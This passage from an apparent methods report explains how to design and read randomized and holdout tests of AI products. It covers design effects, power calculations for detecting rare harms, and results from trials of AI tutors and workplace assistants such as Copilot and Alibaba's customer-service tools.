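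Larger regions contain more of these effects but leave fewer units to randomize. Schools or teams may be better units than regions, because pupils mostly affect others in the same school and office workers mostly affect their own teams. A company can also often use a school's or team's account to control access for everyone in it.

### What grouping costs

Assigning groups makes a test less precise than its number of people suggests. Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so their scores resemble each other, and each additional pupil from a school adds less information than a pupil from somewhere new. Let σ² be the total variance of pupils' scores, ρ the share of that variance that lies between schools (the intraclass correlation), and m the number of pupils in each school. The variance of a school's average score is

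ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If pupils were independent, it would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of pupils by the design effect gives the number of independent pupils who would provide the same information.

Take 100 schools with 200 pupils each and ρ = 0.1:

design effect = 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9

20,000 / 20.9 ≈ 957

The 20,000 pupils therefore provide about as much statistical precision as 957 independent pupils. Doubling the number of pupils in each school raises this effective sample size only to 978, while doubling the number of schools raises it to 1,914. An analyst who ignored the design effect would calculate a standard error too small by a factor of 4.6 (the square root of 20.9) and often mistake chance for an effect.

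Researchers can recover some of this loss by adjusting for each pupil's score before the trial, if they know it. This removes much of the difference between schools. They can also randomize smaller units, such as classrooms, but this raises the risk of interference.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials reported in 2026 assigned AI tutors to groups of students, and their results range from a clear gain to a loss.

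| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of assignment | Classroom | Grade within a school | Instructor |
| Number of units | 48 | 53 | 30 |
| Duration | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use of the tutor | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | Typical student sent a message on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Outcome | Independent mathematics test | District mathematics test | Course grade |
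| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 a year | −0.37 (same course), −0.29 (all courses) |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone, which enrolled 1,763 students in 12 schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly assigned half the mathematics classrooms to use Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Gemini, for two of the four weekly lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards.

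The gain of 0.26 has a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.49. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, a simple trial with about 300 individually assigned students would be as precise. Google also reports a gain of 0.38 for students who completed the 12 hours. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that students who got fewer hours gained nothing.

Google randomized classrooms rather than schools because 12 schools would have left very few units, and it accepted a higher risk of interference. Many teachers taught both Gemini and control classrooms. Monitors at every school recorded only two incidents, in which a student from a control classroom sat in on a Gemini lesson. But one teacher told a focus group about using Gemini to prepare lesson notes "almost every blessed day", and some of that preparation may have reached control classrooms. Google argues that any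 spillover would have made the measured gain smaller. That holds if teachers used good ideas from Gemini in their control classrooms, but not if they put effort into Gemini lessons at the expense of control lessons.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the practice website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The study randomly assigned one or two of the three grades in each school to use it in daily remedial sessions. The estimated gain was 0.06 a year, with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.13. The effect was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, but that difference could easily be chance. A second analysis, which measured progress term by term, found a statistically significant gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term.

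These results measure the effect of the whole package, and Khanmigo may have contributed little to that effect. The typical student messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gain per hour of practice was also similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

The trial also shows how hard it is to keep groups intact for two years. Oreopoulos and Low dropped one school because staff had moved students between grades in violation of the assignment. Students also left the remedial sessions when their scores improved. Following only those who remained would have removed the treatment group's successes from the comparison, so the researchers kept everyone who had ever attended.

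Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomized 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, who taught 2,379 students, within sets of identical or similar courses (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Students in the treatment group could use a chatbot that drew on course materials. Where instructors taught the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90. Across all courses, the drop in grades was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not significant at the 5% level.

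### Why the results differ in sign

Chance may account for some of the spread. The Sierra Leone and Tennessee results differ by 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.12, so they are compatible. The university's result is too far from Sierra Leone's for chance to be a likely explanation. It also looks unusual next to 14 other experiments, for which *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) estimates an average gain of 0.19.

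Students using the chatbot to avoid work cannot plausibly explain the whole fall in grades at the university. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly anyone used it. About 15% of students with access ever did, and 40% of those had a single session. If the whole fall came from users, the effect on each would be around −0.37 / 0.15 = −2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1%, which a few sessions with a chatbot could not plausibly do.

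Being assigned to the chatbot group may have lowered grades in other ways. Instructors who had the chatbot may have taught or set work differently, or students may have made less effort because they knew help was available. Instructors also awarded the grades themselves, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict markers in the treatment group would affect the result. The fall in participation may also reflect instructors' choices, because the measure counts quizzes, discussion posts and submitted assignments, and instructors decide how many of those to set. Bartanen's objection makes the trial weak evidence that using an AI tutor reduces learning, though it does not show that the chatbot was harmless.

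University teaching is not the reason either, since *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Instructors in that trial designed the AI activities for their own classes, and the researchers measured learning mainly through supervised paper exams. At Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in its tutoring mode, which guides students towards an answer. The rest left it in the default mode, which gives the answer directly.

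In the trials with gains, AI was part of the lesson. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around Gemini, and students averaged about 15 hours with it. Reserving time for an AI product does not always get students to use it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports trials in which nearly half the children given session time with an AI reading platform, but no human tutor, never used the platform.

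The control conditions also differed. Sierra Leone has a shortage of qualified teachers, so AI replaced lessons that may have been weaker than those elsewhere. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in some or all of their control sessions, so the new program had less to add. None of the three trials isolates the effect of the AI. In Sierra Leone, that would have required control classrooms with the same devices, pair work and lesson structure but no Gemini.

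### Launching in stages

A company or school system that cannot launch everywhere at once can run an experiment by randomizing the launch order. Units still waiting serve as the control group, and every unit eventually gets the product, which makes the design easier to accept. The 19-university trial randomly assigned 55 classes to start using AI immediately or a term later. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) did the same with individual students in a course on proofs. Students with earlier access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but their scores on a midterm exam taken without AI were not significantly different.

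The comparison ends when the last unit gets the product, so a staged launch over three months cannot measure an effect that takes a year to appear. The safe comparison is with units that have not started yet, because the effect may still be growing in units that started earlier. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 2 points after one month and by 6 after two. School A starts at the beginning of January and school B at the beginning of February. During February, B's score rises by 2 while A's rises by another 4. An analyst who used A as the control group for B's launch would conclude that the tutor lowered scores by 2 points.

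Most companies do not launch in random order. An analyst can still compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change where the product launched) − (change where it had not yet launched)

Comparing the change over time in a place that launched with the change in one that didn't removes any fixed difference between them. But the comparison assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the launch. Choosing the launch order at random would have ensured this on average. Companies tend to start where demand is strongest, the law is simplest or the product works best in the local language, and each of these can be associated with a different trend.

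Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the staggered launch of Google's AI Overviews to estimate how the summaries affected traffic to Wikipedia. To remove differences in subject matter, they compared English articles with the same articles in languages that did not yet have the summaries. The English articles lost traffic relative to the others.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from anything else that affected English readers more. Suppose English traffic fell by 20% and traffic in the other languages fell by 8%. The estimated effect would be 12 percentage points. If English speakers' faster adoption of chatbots had caused 6 of those points, the true effect would be half as large. Checking that the languages followed similar trends before the launch helps, but it cannot rule out another change at the same time as the launch. Language is also an imperfect proxy for exposure,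 because many people who read Wikipedia in English live in countries where Google launched AI Overviews later.

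## How many people a test needs, and why rare harms are hard to see

A fair test can still be too imprecise to detect an effect. Its precision depends on how many people take part and how much the outcome varies between them, and smaller effects require more precision. A company can estimate the number of participants, the variation and the effect size beforehand to judge whether a test is worth running.

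### The formula

By convention, researchers ask for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run randomized trials, gives a formula for the smallest effect that meets this standard. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is equivalent to:

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

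- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, a measure of how much people differ from each other. Multiplied by the square root, it gives the standard error of the difference between the groups.
- 1.96 is the number of standard errors an estimate must be from zero to be significant at the 5% level, counting effects in either direction.
- 0.84 allows for bad luck. Estimates scatter around the true effect, and 80% of them fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below it.

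The true effect therefore has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. *Power Calculations* (Jakiela) uses the same multiplier. In a survey of 1,000 people, half of whom have access to a chatbot, the smallest effect the survey can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.18 standard deviations. It could detect a gain like the one in Sierra Leone (0.26), but detecting a gain of 0.06, as estimated in Tennessee, would take about 8,700 people.

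For two equal groups and an effect of size δ, the formula can be turned round to give the number of people needed in each:

n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Because of the square, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people it happens to. If the share is p₀ without the product and p₁ with it, each group needs

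n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

A test that assigns whole schools or regions needs more people still, by a factor equal to the design effect.

### Why a million shoppers can be too few

Customers of the retailer described earlier spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. If ads raise spending by $0.35, the formula gives a required sample of 15.7 × (75 / 0.35)² ≈ 720,000 people per group.

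This example comes from Lewis and Rao's *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through it in detail. With two million customers split equally, the expected t-statistic is 3.30. With 200,000, it is 1.04, and the test would miss the effect 74% of the time, even at a more lenient significance threshold than the usual 5%. A significant result from a test that small would also be misleading. Its standard error is $0.34, so an estimate has to exceed $0.66 to be significant, which is nearly twice the true effect.

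These numbers are only enough to show that the ads had some effect. The campaign costs $0.14 per customer, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit before advertising costs, so it breaks even at $0.28 of extra sales per customer. At $0.35, it earns a 25% return. To distinguish that return from breaking even, the test would have to detect a difference of $0.07, which takes 25 times as many people, or 18 million per group.

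Lewis and Rao found the same problem in 25 advertising experiments, which large US retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo at a total cost of $2.8 million. The median campaign reached more than a million people, but the median 95% confidence interval on the return was about 100 percentage points wide. A campaign that seemed to break even might have lost half its cost or earned a 50% profit. Only three experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero, and none could reliably distinguish a 10% return from zero.

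Johnson and colleagues found median lifts of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions across 432 experiments on Google's display network, which averaged four million users each. Visits rose significantly in 195 of the 347 experiments that tracked them, but conversions rose significantly in only 53 of 184, even though the researchers had excluded experiments where very few of either were expected. If no campaign had worked, chance would have produced about five significant increases in conversions, so the ads clearly worked in general. But most of the other 131 advertisers could not tell from their own tests whether their ads had worked. An AI company that tests many similar safeguards could likewise pool its results to see whether they work in general.

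### Rare harms

Sales are noisy because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Serious harms are noisier still. Najmi (2016), in *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, measures noise by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient was about 10 for sales in the Yahoo experiments. For an event with probability p, it is √((1 − p) / p), which is about 100 for a harm that affects one person in 10,000. The number of people needed is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so detecting a given percentage change in such a harm takes about 100 times as many people as detecting the same percentage change in sales.

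Suppose that over the period of a test, a harm affects 1.0 in 10,000 people without a chatbot and 1.2 in 10,000 with it. The formula for proportions gives

n = 7.85 × (0.00009999 + 0.00011999) / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million per group

A test of that size would produce, on average, about 432 cases in one group and 518 in the other. The standard error of the difference is √(432 + 518) ≈ 31, so the expected difference of 86 cases is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, as required.

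A holdout from a product that nearly everyone else uses can be smaller. The treatment group is then so large that chance hardly affects its rate, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the holdout. Dropping the treatment group's term from the formula gives

n = 7.85 × 0.00009999 / 0.00002² ≈ 2.0 million

The company would expect about 196 cases in this holdout, compared with 235 among the same number of users outside it. The table shows how the figures change with how rare the harm is and how large the effect is.

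| Rate without the product | 20% rise, each of two equal groups | 20% rise, holdout from a very large population | Doubling, each of two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 43,000 | 19,000 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 430,000 | 200,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 million | 2.0 million | 240,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 43 million | 20 million | 2.4 million |

These figures assume that everyone in the treatment group uses the product and nobody in the control group does. J-PAL's formula divides the smallest detectable effect by the difference in use between the groups. If 80% of one group and 30% of the other use a chatbot, the difference is 50 percentage points instead of 100, and the test needs four times as many people. The survey would then need 4,000 people, the two equal groups roughly 17 million each, and the holdout about 8 million. Groups often differ much less in use than in assignment,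 for reasons explained in a later section.

For a product with a billion users, a holdout of two million is 0.2%, a smaller share than Facebook or Twitter withheld. Even eight million is less than 1%. A company that size has enough people for the test, but it usually has difficulty identifying harmed people equally well in both groups.

### Harms that only the chat logs show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These events are more common than the harm in the example, but OpenAI found them by analysing conversations. People in a holdout have no ChatGPT conversations, so a test that relied on the logs would count no cases among them, however many were in distress.

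The logs can be misleading even when both versions being compared produce them. If people find a new version easier to confide in, more of them will mention their distress, and the count will rise even though nobody is worse off. A version that people find cold could appear to reduce distress.

Detection errors are also a serious problem when the harm is rare. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a classifier that catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 of the 100 people who have the condition and 9,999 who do not. A company using these flags to detect a rise in the condition from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 would need about 410 million people per group, because the false alarms add so much noise.

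### Linking people to outside records

Outcome linkage doesn't rely on the logs. The company, or someone acting for it, matches people in both groups to records that others keep the same way for everyone, such as records of hospital admissions, deaths, exam results or losses reported to banks.

Advertisers have linked records to count purchases in shops. *Over 80 percent of online ad effect is on offline sales* (2017) describes an experiment at Yahoo with a clothing retailer, where counting only online purchases would have missed more than four fifths of the ads' effect. Lewis and colleagues point out that such links require dedicated infrastructure and an outside party to merge the data. To protect privacy, an AI company could likewise have an outside body match users to medical records and return only the totals for each group.

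The matching has to use details that the company collected before it assigned anyone to a group, because people who keep using a product reveal more about themselves. As in conversion-lift studies, matching a larger share of cases in one group than in the other would create a false difference, and adding more people would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Matching the same share in both groups avoids this, but if that share is only half, the test needs twice as many people.

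The product can also change what gets recorded. A chatbot that encourages people to see a doctor may raise depression diagnoses without making anyone more depressed. Deaths and emergency admissions are more reliable measures because they depend less on whether someone seeks help. They are also rarer, so tests that use them need larger groups.

Linking users to health records can make the test too small again. A company may have a billion users, but no health system has records on all of them. A country of six million with perfect records would be too small to detect the rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000, even if everyone took part. The company would have to combine data from several countries and probably ask for consent in each, which would leave out anyone who declined.

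### Getting by with less data

Data from before the test can remove some of the noise. If a person's past spending predicts their spending during the test, the analyst can subtract the prediction and compare what is left. The number of people needed falls by the share of the variance that the prediction explains. Adjusting for past sales reduced the variance by up to 40% in the Yahoo experiments, and Lewis and Rao cite other work that achieved 50%. A 50% reduction has the same effect as doubling the number of people, but it narrows the confidence interval by only 29%.

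Using predictions to reduce the number of people a test needs works well for outcomes such as test scores or hours of use, but hardly at all for rare harms. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users, and a company knows which 1% of users will account for half of all cases. That is a very good prediction by most standards, but those users still have only a 1 in 200 chance of the harm, so the prediction explains only about 0.2% of the variation between people.

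It is more useful for choosing whom to study. Among these high-risk users, the harm affects 50 in 10,000, and detecting a 20% rise takes about 86,000 people per group. To find them, the company would have to screen 17 million users, compared with the 8.6 million it would need for a test of everyone. But it would have to trace outcomes for only 172,000 people, which would help a lot if recording outcomes is the obstacle. It would have to identify the high-risk users from information collected before the test. The result would apply only to those users, and Lewis and Rao give the same warning about testing ads on the most susceptible customers.

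Running a test for longer can make an effect easier or harder to detect. Lewis and Rao show that another week of data improves an ad test only if the effect in that week is more than about half the average so far. If ads raise sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, the effect in the third week must be at least 1.75%, or including that week will add more noise than information. The effects of ads usually fade, so short tests suit them. But a harm that builds up with use, such as dependence on a chatbot, becomes easier to detect with each extra month.

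A company can also measure a more common event that comes before the harm, such as clicking on a scam link instead of losing money to the scam, but the two may not change in proportion. In the Google display-ad experiments, a 10% lift in the number of people who visited an advertiser's site typically went with only a 5.8% lift in the number who converted, because the extra visitors were less likely to buy. The same could happen with a scam warning. If it mostly stops clicks by cautious people who would have backed out before sending any money, a 10% fall in clicks would prevent less than 10% of losses. An intermediate outcome is therefore safest as an early signal, unless earlier trials have measured both outcomes and established how a change in one relates to a change in the other.

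### Missed harms and false alarms

AI products might affect sleep, grades, spending, loneliness and much else, so a company will want to test many outcomes. If it tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the product affects none of them, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of outcomes. With 20 outcomes, the test then needs about 90% more people to keep the same power for each outcome.

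*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, which takes about 70% more people than the usual 5%. That is sensible for a company claiming a new benefit, but when testing for a harm, a stricter level makes a real problem easier to miss unless the test also gets larger. Even the usual standard allows a higher risk of missing an effect than of raising a false alarm. At 80% power, a test misses one in five real effects of the size it was designed for, but it gives a false alarm in only one in 20 cases where there is no effect. J-PAL traces this preference to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who considered false positives the worse mistake. For a serious harm, the preference should arguably be reversed, or at least removed. Removing it by accepting a 5% risk of each error would take about two thirds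 more people than the usual standard.

A reasonable compromise is to name one or two main harms before the test, give them full statistical power with no correction for multiple comparisons, and publish estimates for all the other outcomes and say how many there were. A company then can't choose the most flattering outcomes afterwards, and the number of minor outcomes doesn't determine whether a major harm counts as significant.

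### Reading a null result

J-PAL warns that people may use a null result from an underpowered study to justify ending a programme that works. In a test for harm, the same mistake would be using a null result to justify keeping a product that injures people.

Suppose a company compares two groups of one million people, one with its chatbot and one without, and finds 105 cases of a serious harm in the first group and 100 in the second. The company could truthfully report no significant difference, but the 95% interval runs from 23 fewer cases per million people to 33 more. If the product has a billion users, the result is compatible with anything from 23,000 cases prevented to 33,000 extra cases.

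Finding no cases of a harm is weaker evidence than it sounds. If none of n people suffers the harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. A trial with 300 participants and no serious incidents is compatible with a rate of 1%, which is 100 times the rate in the earlier example. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the same holds for safety tests of AI models, where finding no harm in a fixed number of trials is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer.

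Whether a null result is convincing depends on how large an effect has to be to matter. Najmi describes a study in *The Lancet* that became known for debunking the idea that happiness directly affects mortality. Its interval for deaths from all causes ran from a 6% decrease to a 1% increase, and for deaths from heart disease from a 13% decrease to a 10% increase. A change of 1% can matter to a large online service, so it would usually consider intervals several percent wide too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect.

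A company should therefore decide before the test how large an increase in harm would be unacceptable, and afterwards report whether the whole interval lies below that limit. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people. By the same formula, a test with two equal groups would need about 3.9 million people in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% rise. Ruling out a rise of that size takes nearly as many people as detecting one.

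## What randomized trials of AI assistants at work have found

Employers are well placed to run holdout tests of AI, because they decide who gets a licence and already record much of what their staff do. Detecting an effect on a common outcome, such as the length of a customer chat, also takes far fewer people than detecting an effect on a rare harm, so a few thousand workers can be enough.

### Handing out licences by lottery

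Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and the video-meeting program Teams. When it was new, Microsoft sold each company at most 300 licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft used this shortage to run an experiment. Microsoft recruited 66 large firms, and each agreed to allocate at least 50 licences by lottery among at least twice as many workers. Workers who lost the lottery were the control group for six months. Since there were too few licences for everyone, a lottery was as fair as any other way of allocating them.

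Randomizing individual workers gives the most precision, but teammates share tips and finished work, which is a reason to randomize whole teams. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three trials of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. In one of them, Microsoft assigned 616 developers individually and another 1,130 in teams averaging about six people. The treatment and control groups can also be connected through customers they share. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes a continuing trial at a large technology firm, where all the sales and support employees who deal with a given customer are in the same group.

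An employer can also randomize tasks, so that each worker uses AI for some and not for others. This removes differences between workers from the comparison. But whatever workers learn from the AI carries over to the tasks they do without it, and the design cannot measure the AI's effect on hours or resignations.

As in any holdout test, the employer should choose its outcomes before the trial and measure them the same way for both groups. Bloom and Moore registered their outcomes in May 2026, nearly two years after the trial began, and included two sales measures the firm had already analysed. Cui and colleagues also registered their trials afterwards, because the companies had run them for their own purposes.

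The employer also needs to record who uses the tool, or it cannot distinguish a tool that doesn't help from one that nobody opened. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers offered GitHub Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails, sent five months later, raised the figure to 42.5%. By then developers in the control group wanted Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. The research organization METR ran into a similar difficulty in its experiments with developers, which a later section covers.

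The table compares these trials with others from customer service, retail and IT. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's test of an AI agent that deals with customers by itself while a worker supervises. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes seven experiments in which an online retailer randomized shoppers or products instead of workers. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), Microsoft paid freelance IT administrators to do timed tasks.

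| Trial | People and length | Tool | Take-up | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's assistant | 5,940 customer service workers, 4 weeks | Suggested messages, early 2024 | Used in 22% of chats | Access: chats 1.1% shorter, ratings up 0.04 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Alibaba's AI agent | 647 customer service workers, 17 days | AI that handles simple chats, August 2024 | 6% of chats eligible | Access: chats 3.2% shorter, no clear change in ratings |
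| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 7,137 office workers, 6 months | First release, 2023–24 | Used in 41% of weeks | Access: 1.3 fewer hours of email a week |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,867 developers at three companies, 2 to 8 months | Code completion, 2022–23 | 43% at Microsoft, over 60% at Accenture | Use: 26% more completed pieces of work |
| Online retailer | 30,000 to 13.7 million shoppers or products per experiment, 1 day to 2 months | Seven tools, 2023–24 | Everyone assigned, in most experiments | Sales: from no detectable effect to +16.3% |
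| IT administrators | 162 freelancers, one session | Agent that suggests security policies, 2025 | Not reported | Access: accuracy 48% higher |

All but the last of these tools date from 2022 to 2024, so the estimates are too old to predict what a current model would do in the same job. The problems of design and interpretation mostly still apply.

### Alibaba's assistant for customer service workers

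*Generative AI in Action* gives the most detailed results. Alibaba used ID numbers to randomly assign 2,895 of the 5,940 workers to the treatment group. When a customer wrote about a refund, an exchange or a late delivery, the assistant suggested two messages to the worker, one diagnosing the problem and the other proposing a solution. The worker could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

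| Outcome | Typical level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Rated chats with a score of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with the same problem within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

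The last column estimates the effect of going from never using the suggestions to using them in every chat. Access raised the average worker's daily rate of use by about 25 percentage points, so the researchers in effect divided by 0.25. For the time to identify the problem, measured as a change in its natural logarithm, this gives

effect of use = −0.082 / 0.254 = −0.323

and since e^(−0.323) is 0.72, the time falls by 28%. As the division requires, the 18% of treated workers who never used a suggestion showed no significant effects.

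The assistant improved ratings without solving more problems. The estimate for repeat contacts has a 95% interval of about 0.4 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. The likely reason is that Alibaba's rules determine which refunds and exchanges a worker can offer, and the assistant did not change those rules. An employer would have needed both measures to judge the benefit, because ratings alone would have overstated it and repeat contacts alone would have missed it.

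The effects varied widely between workers. The researchers sorted workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth, 0.19 in the next and 0.08 in the middle one. It had no clear effect in the second-highest fifth and lowered ratings by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem.

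Workers typically handle two or three chats at once, and the researchers suspect that the assistant led the best workers to switch between chats more. Top workers who used it replied more slowly in the later stages and spent an estimated 27% more time away from each chat, though the 27% figure is only weakly significant.

There is some reason to doubt the sizes of these differences. Each worker had received only about 33 ratings in the four weeks before the trial, so a worker's average had a standard error of roughly 0.3 points. Some workers in the lowest fifth had just been unlucky and would have improved without help (regression to the mean). Comparing them with control workers in the same fifth should remove this improvement from the estimate. But treated workers in the lowest fifth improved by 0.80 points in all, almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81. This implies that the control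 workers did not improve at all, which would be surprising. Some of the estimated effect may therefore be regression to the mean. This problem is less likely to affect the rise in repeat contacts, because the researchers did not sort workers by that measure.

A better-known study of customer service, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, found a similar pattern but was not a randomized trial. It followed 5,172 support workers at a business software company that introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, in stages over eight months from late 2020. Keegan reports in *Finally, hard data on a real-world AI business use case* that productivity rose by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, while more experienced workers gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Because the company did not randomize who got the assistant first, the 15% estimate depends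 on the assumption that the early and late groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The finding that assistants of that period helped weaker workers most is still more believable because two studies with different limitations support it.

### Letting an AI agent handle the chat

Six months after the assistant trial, Alibaba tested a system that could handle a whole chat by itself. A worker supervised it and could take over, and an algorithm alerted the worker when the AI seemed stuck or the customer seemed upset. Alibaba's software labelled each chat in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, a form of counterfactual logging. Wang and colleagues could therefore compare chats that the AI handled with the same kind of chat in the control group.

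The AI cut the average length of the 5.8% of chats that were suitable for it by 16.8%. It also lowered ratings for those chats by 0.41 points, although customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. Humans handled the other 94% in both groups, and treated workers' ratings in those chats rose by 0.09 points. With some of their work gone, these workers switched away from their remaining customers less often. An employer that evaluated only the chats the AI handled would have missed this benefit.

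Wang and colleagues also studied when human supervision works. When the algorithm called in a worker because a customer was upset, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in similar control chats. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, the gap was 0.52 points. The researchers conclude that early intervention limits the damage. But this comparison relies on matching, because control chats had no handover to a human. Some of the upset customers would have been just as upset with a human from the start. Alibaba could test this by randomizing how early the algorithm calls for help.

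### Office work and programming

Dillon and colleagues tracked what workers did in Outlook, Teams and Word but could not see the content of their work. Workers who won a Copilot licence cut their weekly email time by 1.3 hours, from an average of 11.7. Time in meetings did not change, and regular Word users did not finish significantly more documents. About nine in ten licence holders tried Copilot, but the average holder used it in only 41% of weeks. Average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use better than anything else the researchers measured.

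The study also reports that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, saved 3.6 hours of email time a week. This figure is 1.3 hours divided by 0.36, the share of workers who became regular users because of the lottery. Like the Sierra Leone figure for students who completed 12 hours, it is probably too high, because occasional users may have saved time too.

For the GitHub Copilot trials, Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests. A pull request is a piece of finished code that a developer submits for review, such as a new feature. They combined the three estimates of the effect of use by weighting each one by 1/(standard error)²:

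| Company | Developers assigned | Change in pull requests | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | +26.1% | 10.3 | |

The manufacturer had the most developers but gets the least weight because it gave everyone access within about six weeks, leaving little time for comparison. The 95% interval on the combined figure runs from 6% to 46%, so the trials establish that Copilot increased output but not by how much. Including an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

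The researchers also estimated the effect from how developers' output changed when they adopted Copilot, ignoring the lottery. This estimate was 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% in the experiment, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18% in the experiment. The experimental estimates are imprecise, but the non-experimental estimate was lower at one company and higher at the other. The errors in the Facebook ad studies also went in both directions.

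Evidence on code quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%.

### Sales and timed tasks

The retailer's largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. It raised sales by 16.3%, with an interval from about 5% to 28%. But shoppers in the control group got only an automatic message that no customer service was available. In further experiments, the chatbot did about as well as human staff, so the 16.3% mostly reflects the value of having some service instead of none. A chatbot with human backup sold 11.5% more than humans alone, although that result was only weakly significant.

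The other tools had smaller effects. AI that interpreted search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish raised sales by 2.9%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. Neither personalized phone notifications nor AI-written titles for Google ads had a significant effect on sales, though the estimate for the ad titles was −4.5%. AI that contested disputed payments won 15% more often, and live translation raised customer satisfaction by 5.2%, but for these two tools Fang and colleagues had only the company's own figures, without significance tests. Managers had chosen the seven uses they thought most promising, so the average gain would probably be smaller across everything a retailer does.

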